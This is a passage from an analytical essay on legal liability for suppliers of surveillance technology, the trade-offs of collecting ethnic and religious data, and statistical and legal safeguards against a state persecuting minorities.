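The International Criminal Court cannot try a company, but it can try a manager or an engineer if it has jurisdiction. Under the Rome Statute, someone who supplies the means for a crime is guilty of aiding it if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. That purpose is hard to prove against a seller whose only motive was profit. Another provision covers a person who intentionally contributes to a group's crime, knowing that the group intends to commit it. This fits a supplier who has seen what the customer does, though prosecutors would still have to show that the sale contributed to the crime.

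National courts have convicted suppliers. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher to death for supplying poison gas to concentration camps while knowing that the camps used it to kill people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq the ingredients of chemical weapons. But the court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because it could not establish that he knew of an intent to destroy the Kurds.

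A server has many more harmless uses than poison gas, so selling one is much weaker evidence that the seller knew how it would be used. Stronger evidence could come from sales material advertising the ability to recognise a minority, or from emails about a detention campaign. French law also allows cases against companies, and in 2021 investigating judges charged the surveillance firm Amesys with complicity in torture over equipment it had sold to Libya. Prosecutions like these usually come years after the harm, but they may deter a supplier more than sanctions that only restrict its future sales.

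### Equality needs data too

A state that leaves ethnicity out of its records also makes discrimination harder to prove. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could measure the bias in childcare benefit checks because it could find out which parents were of foreign descent. It could not have used the population register to test for bias against Muslims, because the register no longer records religion. In West Bengal, researchers had to infer voters' religion from their names. Seltzer and Anderson report that in the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups have been among the strongest supporters of detailed official data. They want evidence for programmes that redress past discrimination, and want the state to recognise that their group exists.

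Opponents reply that nobody can promise who will hold the data in twenty years, as the prewar Dutch register showed. Data can also be misused without an occupation. In 2013 the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept a register of more than 4,000 Roma, including children.

Investigators can often detect discrimination without recording everyone's ethnicity, because they need only rates for whole groups, whereas a persecutor usually needs names. Suppose a benefits office has a million claimants, including 100,000 from a minority. Its software flags 15 percent of the minority but only 5 percent of everyone else. A random sample of 2,000 claimants would include about 200 from the minority, of whom around 30 would have been flagged, compared with 90 of the other 1,800. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, yet the survey would record the ethnicity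 of only one in 500 members of the minority. Samples work less well for very small groups, or for finding discrimination by a single local office.

A trusted third party can test the scores of all claimants for ethnic bias. The benefits office sends an independent statistics agency a code number and a score for each claimant. The agency, which has separate data on ethnicity, calculates how often each group got a high score and sends back only the percentages. The benefits office never learns anyone's ethnicity, but the agency now holds the register that critics fear. In 1942 the US Census Bureau, also a trusted agency, gave the army population counts that helped it round up Japanese Americans.

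Self-declared data lets people choose their own category or refuse to answer. It is also less useful to a persecutor who defines the group differently, as the Nazis did when they counted Christians with Jewish grandparents as Jews. But the people most afraid of the state may be the least likely to answer, and the figures will then understate what happens to them.

Survey designers can protect those who do answer by adding random errors. In one version, each person secretly tosses a coin. After heads they answer truthfully. After tails they toss again, and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth. If p is the real share of the minority, the share who say yes is:

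0.5p + 0.25

If 30 percent say yes, about 10 percent of respondents must belong to the minority. Only a quarter of those who said yes belong to it, so any of them can plausibly deny belonging. That would protect them in a fair court, but less from an official willing to act on a 9 percent chance, as in the earlier example that reversed Blackstone's ratio.

Some tests need no data about real people. For example, an auditor can run two invented applications that differ only in nationality through a risk score and compare the results. This test would have exposed the Dutch childcare model's use of citizenship. It would miss a proxy such as district, because finding one requires knowing who lives there.

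EU law has moved towards allowing more of these checks. Before July 2026, the AI Act let only the developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. An amendment then extended this to organisations that use such systems, and to the developers and users of other AI. More organisations may therefore hold this data, but they may use it only when strictly necessary and must delete it afterwards. The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January.

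### If the state means to persecute

Many of these safeguards are designed for a government that makes mistakes or goes too far but still obeys judges. The table covers a government that has decided to persecute a minority and controls the police, parliament and courts.

| Safeguard | How the state could get around it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Never recording the group | Register people again, infer the group or ask neighbours | Slows it; may protect people whom neighbours and names do not give away |
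| Deleting every copy | Collect new data | Protects people's past, but not what they do next |
| Keeping the linking file or key abroad | Press the foreign holder, or collect the data again | Holds for old records while the foreign holder refuses |
| Separate databases at home | Order every office to hand over its part | Slows it by days or months |
| Surveys of a small sample | Seize the answers | Protects nearly everyone outside the sample |
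| Confidentiality laws, AI bans and court rulings | Change the law, ignore it or replace the judges | Fails |
| Criminal liability | Protect its own officials | Cannot stop it, but may deter foreign suppliers |

The most reliable safeguards limit what data the state can seize, and they have to be in place before the danger is obvious. None stops a government from registering people anew, as the German occupiers of the Netherlands did in 1941. But a new registration takes time, alerts the people it targets, and works only if most of them comply. Dutch Jews had little reason to refuse, since the authorities usually had their religion on file already. A minority whose religion appears in no record would have more to gain by refusing, especially if its members knew what had happened to the Dutch Jews.

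Automatic data collection takes away much of people's choice about whether to be recorded, because cameras can register worshippers who never fill in a form. Deleting old footage does not prevent this if the cameras are still running. A town that takes the risk seriously would therefore also have to decide where not to put cameras. A later government would then need money, installers and time to put them there.

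Legal safeguards matter most while a government still obeys its courts. The SyRI judges stopped a system used to look for fraud, and the state complied. The judgment would not restrain future rulers who dismissed the judges, but they would have one less working system to take over.
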